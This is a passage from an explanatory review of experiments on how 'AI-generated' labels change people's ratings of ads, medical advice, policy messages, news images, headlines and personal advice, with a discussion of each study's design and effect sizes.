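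In the loan experiment, by contrast, telling customers before the conversation was the harmful option. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether disclosure changes what customers believe. The loan customers would otherwise have thought they were talking to a person. People who order pizza by clicking buttons have probably guessed that nobody is typing, so they learn little from a notice beforehand.

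### Crowdfunding and advertisements

Companies rarely let researchers assign labels at random, but a change in a website's rules can produce a rougher comparison. In August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began to require creators to explain how their projects use AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared what happened to AI projects with what happened to other projects over the same period:

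effect = (AI projects after − AI projects before) − (other projects after − other projects before)

The second bracket removes changes that affected the whole site, such as a bad year for crowdfunding. By this measure, the rule cut the money that AI projects raised by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%, so the average backer pledged about a fifth less.

Unlike random assignment, this method can't rule out other changes that affected only AI projects. For instance, cheap image generators may have filled the site with hasty AI projects around the same time. The rule also made creators explain what the AI did, and perhaps made backers look at it more closely, but it presumably didn't introduce the word "AI", because Wang and Liang identified even the earlier projects by searching for keywords.

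What a disclosure says about the use of AI seems to matter. In four online experiments, Wang and Liang changed one feature of each of several real Kickstarter disclosures. People were less willing to pledge when the AI did more of the work, apparently because they thought the creator was less competent. They were more willing when the disclosure was detailed and sounded authentic. Very enthusiastic wording backfired, which Wang and Liang link to suspicions of AI washing. All the participants read about some use of AI, so they weren't reacting to the word alone. The results are consistent with people using a disclosure to infer how much skill and effort went into a project.

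Who attaches the label may also matter. Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* quotes the researcher Daniel Villanova, who found that people reacted less negatively when a company disclosed that it used AI to reply to reviews than when the review platform labelled the reply.

In another field test, Hyesoo Lee, Ghose (who also worked on the car experiment) and two colleagues ran ads on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, ads that AI created from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%.

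The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the 31.5% drop comes from comparing labelled AI ads with unlabelled human ads, so it reflects differences in both the ad and the label. If the two percentages share the same human baseline, the labelled AI ads got 0.685 times as many clicks as the human ads, and the unlabelled AI ads got 1.19 times as many. The ratio is 0.58, so the label would have cut clicks on AI ads by about 42%. The 31.5% figure is smaller because the AI images' better performance offset part of the label's effect, as in the invented example of the weather apps.

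People can also react to AI in an ad that has no label. *AI in disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad views on another platform, found that AI-generated images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they did not "look like AI". The platform did not assign the images at random, and advertisers who make convincing AI images may be better at advertising generally. But if viewers did recognise and avoid AI-looking images, they were reacting to how the images looked rather than to the word "AI".

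None of these advertising results shows how many sales a label loses. A click comes even earlier in the buying process than an appointment with a dealer, and an advertiser that counts only clicks can misjudge whether a label helps or hurts sales, as well as by how much. If the car marketplace had tracked nothing after appointments, it would have concluded that labelling its balanced summaries "AI-Generated" was good for business.

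## Medical advice and policy messages attributed to AI, to a person or to no one

On the car marketplace, the AI label appeared about twice as harmful when compared with a human label as when compared with no label. The choice of comparison also matters in research on advice. If people rate advice higher when it is attributed to a doctor than to a chatbot, the doctor's name may have raised the ratings, the chatbot's name may have lowered them, or both.

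In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave all participants the same medical advice and varied only its stated author. Participants read four exchanges from a supposed online health service. In each, a patient asked one question, for example about giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy, and got one answer. A third of the participants read that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI chatbot had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. Only the last label was true, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited and added to them.

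In the first study, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the answers from 1 to 7. The answers seemed slightly less reliable (d = 0.28) and slightly less empathetic (d = 0.27) to them when labeled as coming from AI than when labeled as coming from a doctor.

The label had no detectable effect on how easy people found the answers to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not rate AI lower on everything. Readers can also judge clarity for themselves, but most can't check whether advice about a colonoscopy is reliable, so they have more reason to judge reliability by the stated author.

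The second study repeated the experiment with 1,230 people who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Answers attributed to a doctor again rated higher for reliability and empathy but not for clarity. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had been involved (d of at least 0.31). At the end, everyone could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The label made little difference to how many did, with 19.3% saving the link to the doctors' service, 18.5% the chatbot's and 22.9% the combined service's.

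The link result is weak evidence that people will use medical AI despite their low ratings of it. With 410 people per group, the true gap could be anything from about 6 percentage points in the doctors' favour to 5 in the chatbot's. Some people may also have saved the chatbot's link out of curiosity, without intending to follow its advice. And they had been judging answers to other people's questions, so their own health was not at stake.

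### Did AI lose or did the doctor gain?

These studies had no unlabelled condition, so they can't directly show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the doctor label raised them. But people rated answers attributed to a doctor and an AI together about as low as those attributed to the AI alone. If a doctor's involvement raised ratings, the joint answers should have been rated somewhat higher. This suggests that the AI label lowered ratings, unless people think that a doctor who uses AI pays less attention to each patient and so don't rate the answers higher for the doctor's involvement.

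For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina in late 2023. Members read replies to patients who had written about a prescription refill, a side effect or a scan that might show cancer. Each reply came with a note attributing it to AI, a note attributing it to the doctor, or no note.

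On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower with the AI note than with the doctor note, and 0.09 points lower than with no note. The doctor note and no note did not differ significantly. By these estimates, the AI note lowering satisfaction accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the AI and doctor notes. However, the 95% interval for the difference between the AI note and no note runs from 0.01 to 0.17, so the true share could be almost none or all of the gap. The 0.09-point loss was small, and smaller than the 0.30 points by which people preferred replies that an AI had actually written.

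The AI note did not lower ratings detectably more for replies about possible cancer than for replies about refills. This doesn't fit the claim from the television experiment that an AI label does more damage when more can go wrong, although Cavalier and colleagues may have had too few participants to detect such a difference. They also asked people to rank five ways of disclosing AI. The most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". People could have preferred it because it names a doctor or because it avoids the term "AI".

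In a later experiment, every condition included a human doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 to 3.32 with AI for administration (d = 0.28) and to about 3.15 with AI for diagnosis or treatment (d of about 0.4 for each).

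A bonus for having a human can't explain this result, so mentioning AI did lower these doctors' ratings. But participants were rating a person who had chosen to use AI and advertise it, and they may have drawn conclusions about the doctor from those choices. Even using AI for administration made a doctor seem less empathetic, perhaps because it suggested an impersonal practice. No advertisement showed a doctor using some other new technology, which might also have put people off.

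### Policy messages with three labels

Labeling political messages as AI-generated made almost no difference to how persuasive they were. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a policy claim, such as that colleges should pay their athletes. They then read a message of about 100 words supporting the claim and rated the claim again. The researchers picked issues that people don't discuss much, so that opinions would be easier to change.

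OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, which contained statistics and a quotation from an expert. The researchers corrected its factual errors. One group read that the message came from an "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another read that it came from a policy expert with the same training, and the third read only that it was "information".

Agreement rose by an average of 9.74 points overall, 9.44 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjusting for topic and starting opinions, the researchers estimated the AI label's effect at +0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96) and −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80).

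Neither difference is significant, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large effect. Both exclude a loss of 3 points, the difference the researchers had planned the sample to detect. The AI label probably reduced the messages' effect by less than a fifth compared with no label. Every group read a message, so part of the 9.74 points may come from demand effects, but these should have been about equal in all three groups.

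In the AI group, 94.6% passed a check of whether they believed the label. The check was lenient, because people also passed if they hadn't wondered about the author before the researchers asked. Still, the label was hard to miss, because participants had to choose one of ten numbered "expert AI models" before reading the message.

When the researchers excluded everyone who failed the check, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (p = .063), while the gap between AI and no label stayed near zero. But 57 people failed under the human label because they correctly suspected that a machine had written the message, and only 29 failed under the AI label. Excluding those 57 may have left a more trusting group under the human label, so the larger gap is weak evidence that a human label helps.

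The result may not apply to every reader or every label. Older participants were 3.13 points less persuaded under the AI label than under the human one (p = .044 after a correction for multiple tests), although the abstract describes the overall pattern as robust across ages. Both labels described the author as an expert, which may have made up for any distrust of AI, so a plain "AI-generated" label might be less persuasive.

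### What people assume when there is no label

Among people who saw no label on the policy message, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many people who saw the AI label would therefore have suspected an AI author without it. If the unsure readers count as halfway between the two beliefs, the unlabelled group was already 46% of the way to believing that AI wrote the message. Comparing the AI label with no label then captures only about half the effect of switching from a human author to an AI one.

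Patients who write to their doctor have less reason to suspect that AI wrote the reply. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that their participants assumed a human author unless told otherwise, though they did not ask participants about this. Such an assumption would explain why naming the doctor added so little.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, make a similar argument about short videos. They showed 618 South Korean adults a video of either a hand writing with a fountain pen or a fast finger dance. People had made both videos, but Lim and colleagues labelled them "AI Generated" or "Creator Made", or left them unlabelled. Participants then rated how much time, energy and practice had gone into the video.

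The average ratings in the three experiments that used all three labels are:

| Experiment | Measure | AI label | No label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Satisfied with the reply | 78.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Policy messages | Rise in agreement (0 to 100) | 9.44 | 9.35 | 10.73 |
| Policy messages | Perceived accuracy (0 to 100) | 63.5 | 63.9 | 64.8 |
| Short videos | Perceived effort (1 to 7) | 3.48 | 4.19 | 4.40 |

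The AI label lowered the perceived effort behind the videos by 0.7 points (d of about 0.5). The human label did not raise it significantly, and Lim and colleagues conclude that people assume a human maker by default. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the AI penalty, because the 0.21-point gain from the human label has a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.44, so "Creator Made" may have helped a little. However, on the car marketplace, a human label on review summaries did raise purchases compared with no label.

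It is also reasonable to assume that an AI-generated video took less effort, because if the label had been true, nobody would have practised the finger dance. Someone can therefore give a lower estimate of the effort without having anything against AI. In the medical studies, by contrast, people rated the reliability of advice that they could read in full.

The policy message researchers argue that a law requiring AI labels should be judged by comparing an AI label with no label, because human writing would carry none. But such a law could change what people assume about unlabelled content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) warn in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that readers may trust inaccurate text too much if they assume a missing label means a human wrote it. Lim and colleagues expect that if AI content comes to dominate, people would instead be unsure about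 anything unlabelled, and "human-made" could become valuable.

### Rating a source and being moved by it

Wang and colleagues also found that an AI label can make an article seem less accurate without changing support for the policy it describes. In mid-2024, they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The sample came from randomly selected addresses, so it should represent the public better than the volunteers in most online experiments. For about half the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

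This label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy hardly changed (−0.022 points on a five-point scale, p = .616). Wang and colleagues suggest that interest is an immediate reaction to the text, while support depends on people's longer-held political views.

However, the researchers measured support only once, and everyone read an article, so the experiment can't show whether the article persuaded anybody. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to weaken. The policy messages did change opinions, but the AI label didn't significantly lower their perceived accuracy. Together, the experiments make it plausible that a label can make a message less credible without weakening its persuasive effect, but neither experiment shows both results.

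The two experiments' results on accuracy may differ because readers who saw no label made different assumptions about who wrote the text. Wang and colleagues designed their article to look like a BBC News page, so readers without a label probably pictured a journalist. The policy message had no such setting, and nearly a third of the readers who saw it without a label thought AI had written it. The labels also differed, and "ChatGPT" may sound less authoritative than "expert AI model".

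Familiarity with AI also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues had half their participants first read a short passage saying that news organisations had started to use generative AI. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the passage and by only about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues had expected the passage to make the penalty larger, but they suggest that it made AI-written news seem normal.

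For medical advice, the source seems to affect people's opinion of the adviser more than their opinion of what the patient should do. In a July 2025 experiment with 1,502 American adults, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, attributed advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the human nurse as more competent than the AI nurse, with a d of about 0.6. Judging by the published averages and intervals, the human nurse's advantage was about 0.4 for the credibility of the advice and about 0.2 for whether the patient should take it. This experiment also had no unlabelled group.

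The videos show a similar decline. The AI label lowered perceived effort by 0.7 points. But people's intention to like, save or follow such videos to get more of them recommended fell by only about 0.18 points, based on adding up the paths in Lim and colleagues' mediation analysis.

The source may still affect decisions. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. It separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" among those deciding. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues and Landrum and colleagues, the advice was for someone else. A patient choosing a treatment might care more about who recommended it.

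The content of a message can also affect ratings more than its source does. Landrum and colleagues showed some people advice that matched common expectations, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort, and others accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. When asked whether the patient should take the advice, people rated the expected advice 0.28 points higher than the surprising advice, but the human nurse only 0.16 points higher than the AI nurse. Someone who doubts a chatbot's competence may still agree that a person with chest pain should go to hospital, because they already thought so.

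## Real and AI-made news images shown with and without a source label

The policy message experiment and most of the medical ones varied only the label on a text. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) varied both the picture in a news article and its caption.

In the experiment, 2,870 British adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, an academic-led news site. Half saw the news agency photograph that originally accompanied it. The other half saw a copy made with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which closely matched the photograph's composition and lighting. Only some people in each half saw a caption, which was either the photograph's normal credit, "EPA-EFE/Caroline Brehman", or, for the copy, "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

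People then chose whether to receive the site's free weekly newsletter, an option they had known about while reading. Only afterwards did the researchers ask whether the picture was AI-generated, and people had to answer yes or no. The last two columns of this table follow from the published regression estimates:

| Picture | Caption | Said it was AI | Signed up | Signed up, if they said AI | Signed up, if they said real |
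|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | None | 47.2% | 36.5% | 31.3% | 41.1% |
| Photograph | Credit | 42.9% | 39.3% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| AI copy | None | 45.8% | 37.0% | 31.5% | 41.8% |
| AI copy | "AI-generated" | 51.6% | 37.2% | 33.5% | 41.2% |

On average, neither the picture nor the caption made a significant difference to sign-ups. Without captions, sign-ups were 0.5 points higher for the AI copy than for the photograph. Adding the AI label raised them by another 0.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 5.

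Nobody saw the real photograph labelled as AI, so this is not quite the full two-by-two design. The two captions also differed in content, with one crediting a photographer and the other naming a machine. The experiment can therefore measure the effect of the AI label only on the AI copy.

### A caption that few people took in

The label had little chance to affect sign-ups because it hardly changed whether people thought the picture was made by AI. Nearly half of the readers thought the real photograph was AI-generated when it had no caption. Of those who saw the AI copy with a caption saying it was AI-generated, only 51.6% identified it as AI a minute or two later. That is close to chance and 5.8 percentage points more than without the caption. Readers didn't rush, spending more than 90 seconds on the article on average, but they may have read the text and ignored the caption.

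If believing a picture is AI-made lowers sign-ups by 10 points, a caption that leads an extra 5.8% of readers to believe this would lower sign-ups by about 0.6 points (0.058 × 10). Detecting a loss that small would take roughly 100,000 people in each group. The average result therefore suggests that a small caption under one picture does an outlet little harm, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen if everyone noticed the caption.

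Labels can have larger effects when people notice them. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts in which the claim was true or false and the image was human-made or AI-generated. AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, as intended. But people also became more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have used the labels to judge whether the claim was true, although the labels described only the image.

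### Does believing that a picture is AI put readers off?

People who said the picture was AI-made were less likely to sign up, whichever picture they had seen. Without captions, the gap was 9.8 points for the photograph and 10.3 for the AI copy. With captions, it was 6.2 and 7.7 points. They also thought less of the outlet. Among people who saw the photograph without a credit, those who said it was AI-made rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 2.92 out of 5, while those who said it was real rated it at 3.51.

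Adena and colleagues conclude that "beliefs drive behavior". They also write that AI images raise sign-ups by about 10 points when they go unnoticed, but this boost comes from how they grouped people. They compared the pictures among people who misjudged the picture's origin. Of those who saw the photograph and called it AI, 31.3% signed up, compared with 41.8% of those who saw the AI copy and called it real. The comparison is therefore between suspicious and unsuspicious readers. Among people who thought the picture was real, sign-ups were about the same for the AI copy (41.8%) and the photograph (41.1%).

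The conclusion that belief lowers sign-ups has the same weakness as most mediation analyses, because the researchers randomly assigned the pictures and captions but not the beliefs. People who distrust the media in general may be quicker to suspect that a news photograph is fake and also less interested in a newsletter.

General distrust could also explain why people who called the uncaptioned photograph AI trusted the researchers less, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. A generally distrustful person would doubt the picture, the outlet and the researchers alike. Adena and colleagues suggest instead that suspicion of the picture spread to whoever had presented the article. Adjusting for demographics, politics and familiarity with the media reduced the gap for the photograph only from 9.8 to 8.2 points, but those characteristics are a poor measure of how trusting someone is.

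Causation could also run the other way. People chose whether to sign up before they answered the question about the picture, and about half of them were apparently guessing. Someone who had found the article dull and turned down the newsletter may have been more likely to guess "AI".

*Beauty Is Human* found the same kind of link in an online test in which 9,152 people guessed which of 50 pictures were AI-made and named a favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The link was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones, so it did not come from people correctly recognising human work. Liking a picture could have led people to judge it human-made, or judging it human-made could have led them to like it.

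The same study reanalysed a poetry experiment that helps a little with this question. Some readers rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them, and guessed after each one whether it was by a human or an AI. They rated the poems they thought were human 0.89 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the ones they thought were AI. Other readers were randomly told either that a named poet or that an AI program had written the poems, and those given a poet's name rated them 0.81 points higher. If readers' own beliefs affect them as much as a label does, belief could explain most of the 0.89-point gap. But the two effects could be similar in size by coincidence, and the human label named famous poets, whose reputations may have raised the ratings.

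### Using the captions to test the belief

Random assignment did change beliefs slightly, and Adena and colleagues used this in an instrumental-variable analysis. Such an analysis uses only the part of a belief that the experiment itself moved, which removes the problem of distrustful readers. Adding a caption changed the share of people who said "AI" by about 10 points more for the AI copy than for the photograph. It also changed sign-ups by about 2.7 points less. If captions affect sign-ups only through this belief, the effect of the belief is:

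−2.7 points / 0.10 = −27 points

This estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 99 points to a gain of 44, because the captions changed beliefs so little. The same method gave a significant negative effect on the outlet's perceived quality, but it assumes that the captions affected ratings only by changing beliefs about the picture's origin, which may well be false. A photographer's credit can make a site look professional even to people who never doubted the photograph, and an AI label can make it look honest. The researchers also asked people about AI before they rated the outlet, which may have made the picture's origin seem more important than it had while they were reading.

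A stronger test would put a label that nearly everyone notices on both the real photograph and the AI copy. The policy message experiment used a label that noticeable, and the label still had no detectable effect on persuasion.

### Readers who judge an outlet by its pictures

To explain their results, Adena and colleagues offer a model in which readers treat an AI-looking picture as a clue about the outlet. The outlet is either careful or careless, and readers can't observe which. They start with a probability π that it is careful. A careful outlet shows them a picture that looks like AI with probability *c*, and a careless one does so with a higher probability *k*. By Bayes' rule, a reader who thinks the picture is AI should revise the probability that the outlet is careful to:

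π × c / (π × c + (1 − π) × k)

Suppose a reader starts out 60% sure that the outlet is careful, and that *c* is 40% and *k* is 60%. If the picture looks like AI, that probability falls to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.24), or 50%. If the picture looks real, it rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. Readers sign up when they expect future newsletters to be worth the trouble of receiving them, so more of them sign up when the picture looks real.

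The model also explains why the averages barely differed. About 31% of people who said "AI" would sign up, compared with about 41% of those who said "real", but the share who said "AI" ranged only from 42.9% to 51.6% across the groups. The predicted sign-up rates therefore range only from 35.8% to 36.7%.

Part of the model fits the data badly, however. A picture that looks like AI is a useful clue only if careless outlets show such pictures more often. Adena and colleagues use the answers about the photograph to represent careful outlets and the answers about the AI copy to represent careless ones. Without captions, people called the photograph AI slightly more often than the AI copy, so a perfectly rational reader would have ignored whether a picture looked like AI. The captions made that impression slightly informative. The model therefore predicts a larger gap in sign-ups with captions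 than without, but the gap was smaller with captions, though this difference could be chance.

The model could still be right if readers overestimate their ability to spot AI, which seems likely enough. But the data would also fit if no readers changed their opinion of the outlet. They may have started with different opinions of it, and those who trusted it less may have been quicker to call any picture AI.

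### What people think "AI-generated" means

One reader who saw the AI caption said, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated." Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested whether such assumptions cause the negative reaction to the label.

Their first study, in the late summer of 2023, had 1,976 American participants. Everyone saw posts about the same 16 news stories, half true and half false. Each story had an original headline written by a person and another that ChatGPT wrote from the full article. The researchers labelled some headlines as AI-generated, including some that people had written. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, either how accurate the headlines were or how willing they were to share them.

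Unlike the news picture experiment, this design includes a false AI label, applied to headlines written by humans. The label lowered ratings by a similar amount whether or not it was correct. Ratings fell by 0.17 points for ChatGPT's headlines and by 0.12 to 0.20 points for human headlines, depending on which unlabelled headlines served as the comparison. The label also lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as those of false ones.

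The technology effect was in the opposite direction. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. The label lowered their rating of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.21 points, so they rated a labelled ChatGPT headline about as accurate as an unlabelled human one. An editor who compared only those two kinds of headline would have missed both effects, as the journalist did with the invented weather apps.

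All these effects are small. Labelling false headlines as false lowered ratings by 0.56 points, over three times as much as labelling headlines as AI-generated, so people don't take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The AI labels didn't detectably change how people rated the unlabelled headlines around them, which differs from what Höltervennhoff and colleagues found for images.

In March 2024, Altay and Gilardi ran a second study with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Everyone saw ten headlines and rated each one for both accuracy and sharing. One group saw no labels. In the other four, every ChatGPT headline had the same label, but people read different explanations of what "AI-generated" meant:

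| Explanation of "AI-generated" | Effect of the label, compared with no label |
|---|---|
| None | −0.10 |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft | Not significant |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who read no explanation reacted much like those who read that AI had done everything. They rated the labelled headlines 0.14 points lower than people who read that AI had only polished the text, and 0.11 points lower than people who read that it had written a draft. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume AI did everything unless told otherwise.

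This is good evidence that the word alone doesn't cause the penalty. All four groups saw the same label, but there was no detectable penalty when people read that a journalist had been in charge. If people had disliked the term for its associations or its marketing tone, explaining how the newsroom worked should have made less difference.

However, people who had read no explanation of the label may not have assumed full automation. When asked what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a seven-point scale), but on average they disagreed that AI chose the topic (3.29). They seem to have pictured an AI writer, perhaps with a human editor. The explanation in the last row of the table said that AI did both, so we can't tell from the study which of the two lowered the ratings.

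The milder explanations may also have worked because they mentioned a journalist. Hearing that a professional was involved may reassure people even if they had never assumed that AI worked alone. Researchers could separate these possibilities by telling one group that AI wrote the whole article and an editor checked it, and telling another only how much of the text AI wrote.

Altay and Gilardi point out that two earlier teams explicitly told their participants that the AI worked with little or no human help. If a newspaper uses AI to tidy up its journalists' prose and explains that to its readers, they may react differently.

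Two other studies support the idea that people respond more to who did the work than to the wording. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people judge how logical online comments were. Among the 415 who correctly recalled the label they had seen, comments with faulty reasoning scored 3.35 when the label named only a human, and the score was the same when it named a human and then AI. They scored 2.59 when the label named AI before the human, and 2.48 when it named only AI. Faulty comments with no label scored lowest, at 2.35, so the human label had apparently made bad arguments look better.

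*The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared literary passages by people and by GPT-4, with correct, false or no labels. Human judges chose a passage more often when its label named a human author, a bias of 13.7 percentage points (34.3 for AI models doing the same task). The bias was about as large whether the labels said "AI-authored" or "written by an award-winning AI". This suggests that flattering wording doesn't help much, but every version contained the term "AI", so the study didn't test whether a description without it would have done better.

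### Dating advice from ChatGPT

People can prefer AI's work when they don't know its source, yet rate it lower when they know it came from AI. In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), Osborne and Bailey first asked 283 people whether they would rather get advice from a human or an AI. The preference for humans was strongest for advice about relationships, at 81 on a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a strong preference for a human.

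They then asked 95 online workers and ChatGPT for advice to a friend who found it hard to be authentic when dating. Another 168 people rated ChatGPT's answer and one of the human answers without being told the sources. In a separate study, 527 people rated only ChatGPT's answer. Half read that ChatGPT had written it, and half that another online worker had. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

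| The advice is… | Human answers, source hidden | ChatGPT's answer, source hidden | ChatGPT's answer, credited to a worker | ChatGPT's answer, credited to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 5.23 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 5.30 |
| High quality | 4.98 | 6.02 | 5.74 | 5.41 |
| Authentic | 5.62 | 6.01 | 5.78 | 5.02 |

When the sources were hidden, ChatGPT's answer was rated higher on all three measures, even though relationships were the topic on which people least wanted an AI's advice. Crediting the answer to ChatGPT instead of a worker lowered all three ratings, especially authenticity (d = 0.59), and made people less willing to recommend the advice (5.32 versus 5.72).

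The label had a smaller effect than the technology on quality ratings but a larger one on authenticity ratings. For quality, ChatGPT's advantage of 1.04 points was about three times the label's 0.33-point reduction, so even the openly labelled answer scored higher than the human ones. For authenticity, the label lowered the rating by 0.76 points and ChatGPT's advantage was only 0.39, so the labelled answer scored lower than the human ones. People can judge from the text whether an answer is useful, but whether advice is genuine depends partly on who is giving it, so a low authenticity rating for a chatbot may reflect an accurate understanding of the word more than a bias.

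These comparisons are rough, because they combine two studies with different participants and nobody rated human advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The AI advice in every column is also a single ChatGPT answer. The human answers came from paid workers with no particular expertise, and some of them may have used a chatbot. The example that Osborne and Bailey print includes advice to "embrace vulnerability and open communication", which sounds somewhat like chatbot writing.

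In two further studies, people compared ChatGPT's answer with advice they had written themselves. They rated its quality about the same as their own when they knew ChatGPT had written it (5.60 against 5.47), but clearly higher than their own when they thought another worker had (6.01 against 5.34). Osborne and Bailey suspect that people feel threatened by a machine that produces human-like advice, but they say the reason for the lower rating is unclear.

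### Feeling heard by a machine

*AI can help people feel heard*, by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, comes closer to a full two-by-two test. People received a reply from an AI or an untrained person and were told, truthfully or falsely, who had written it. They felt more heard when an AI had actually written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it.

According to USC (2024), the researchers' university, the two effects were similar in size and essentially cancelled out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises the experiment as showing that people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were correctly labelled. People with a more positive attitude to AI showed a smaller penalty, so the balance may shift if attitudes change.

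*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a later experiment in which AI wrote all the replies. People rated the replies labelled as human as more empathetic, but the more strongly they believed that AI had edited one of these replies, the less empathetic they found it. As with the news pictures, the researchers didn't assign this suspicion at random, and an unconvincing reply may have caused it.

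The technology effect also depends on how people use AI. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* compared personal stories written by people with stories written by ChatGPT. Without author labels, readers felt less empathy for stories from a ready-made ChatGPT collection than for human ones (3.83 against 4.01). But they felt more empathy for stories ChatGPT wrote in response to their own experiences (4.30 against 3.96).

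Empathy for ChatGPT's stories was lower when readers knew who wrote them, by 0.22 points for the ready-made stories and 0.28 for the tailored ones. Empathy for the human stories changed by less than 0.1 points in either comparison. The drop was similar for both kinds of AI story, but it put the ready-made stories further behind the human ones and removed most of the tailored stories' lead.
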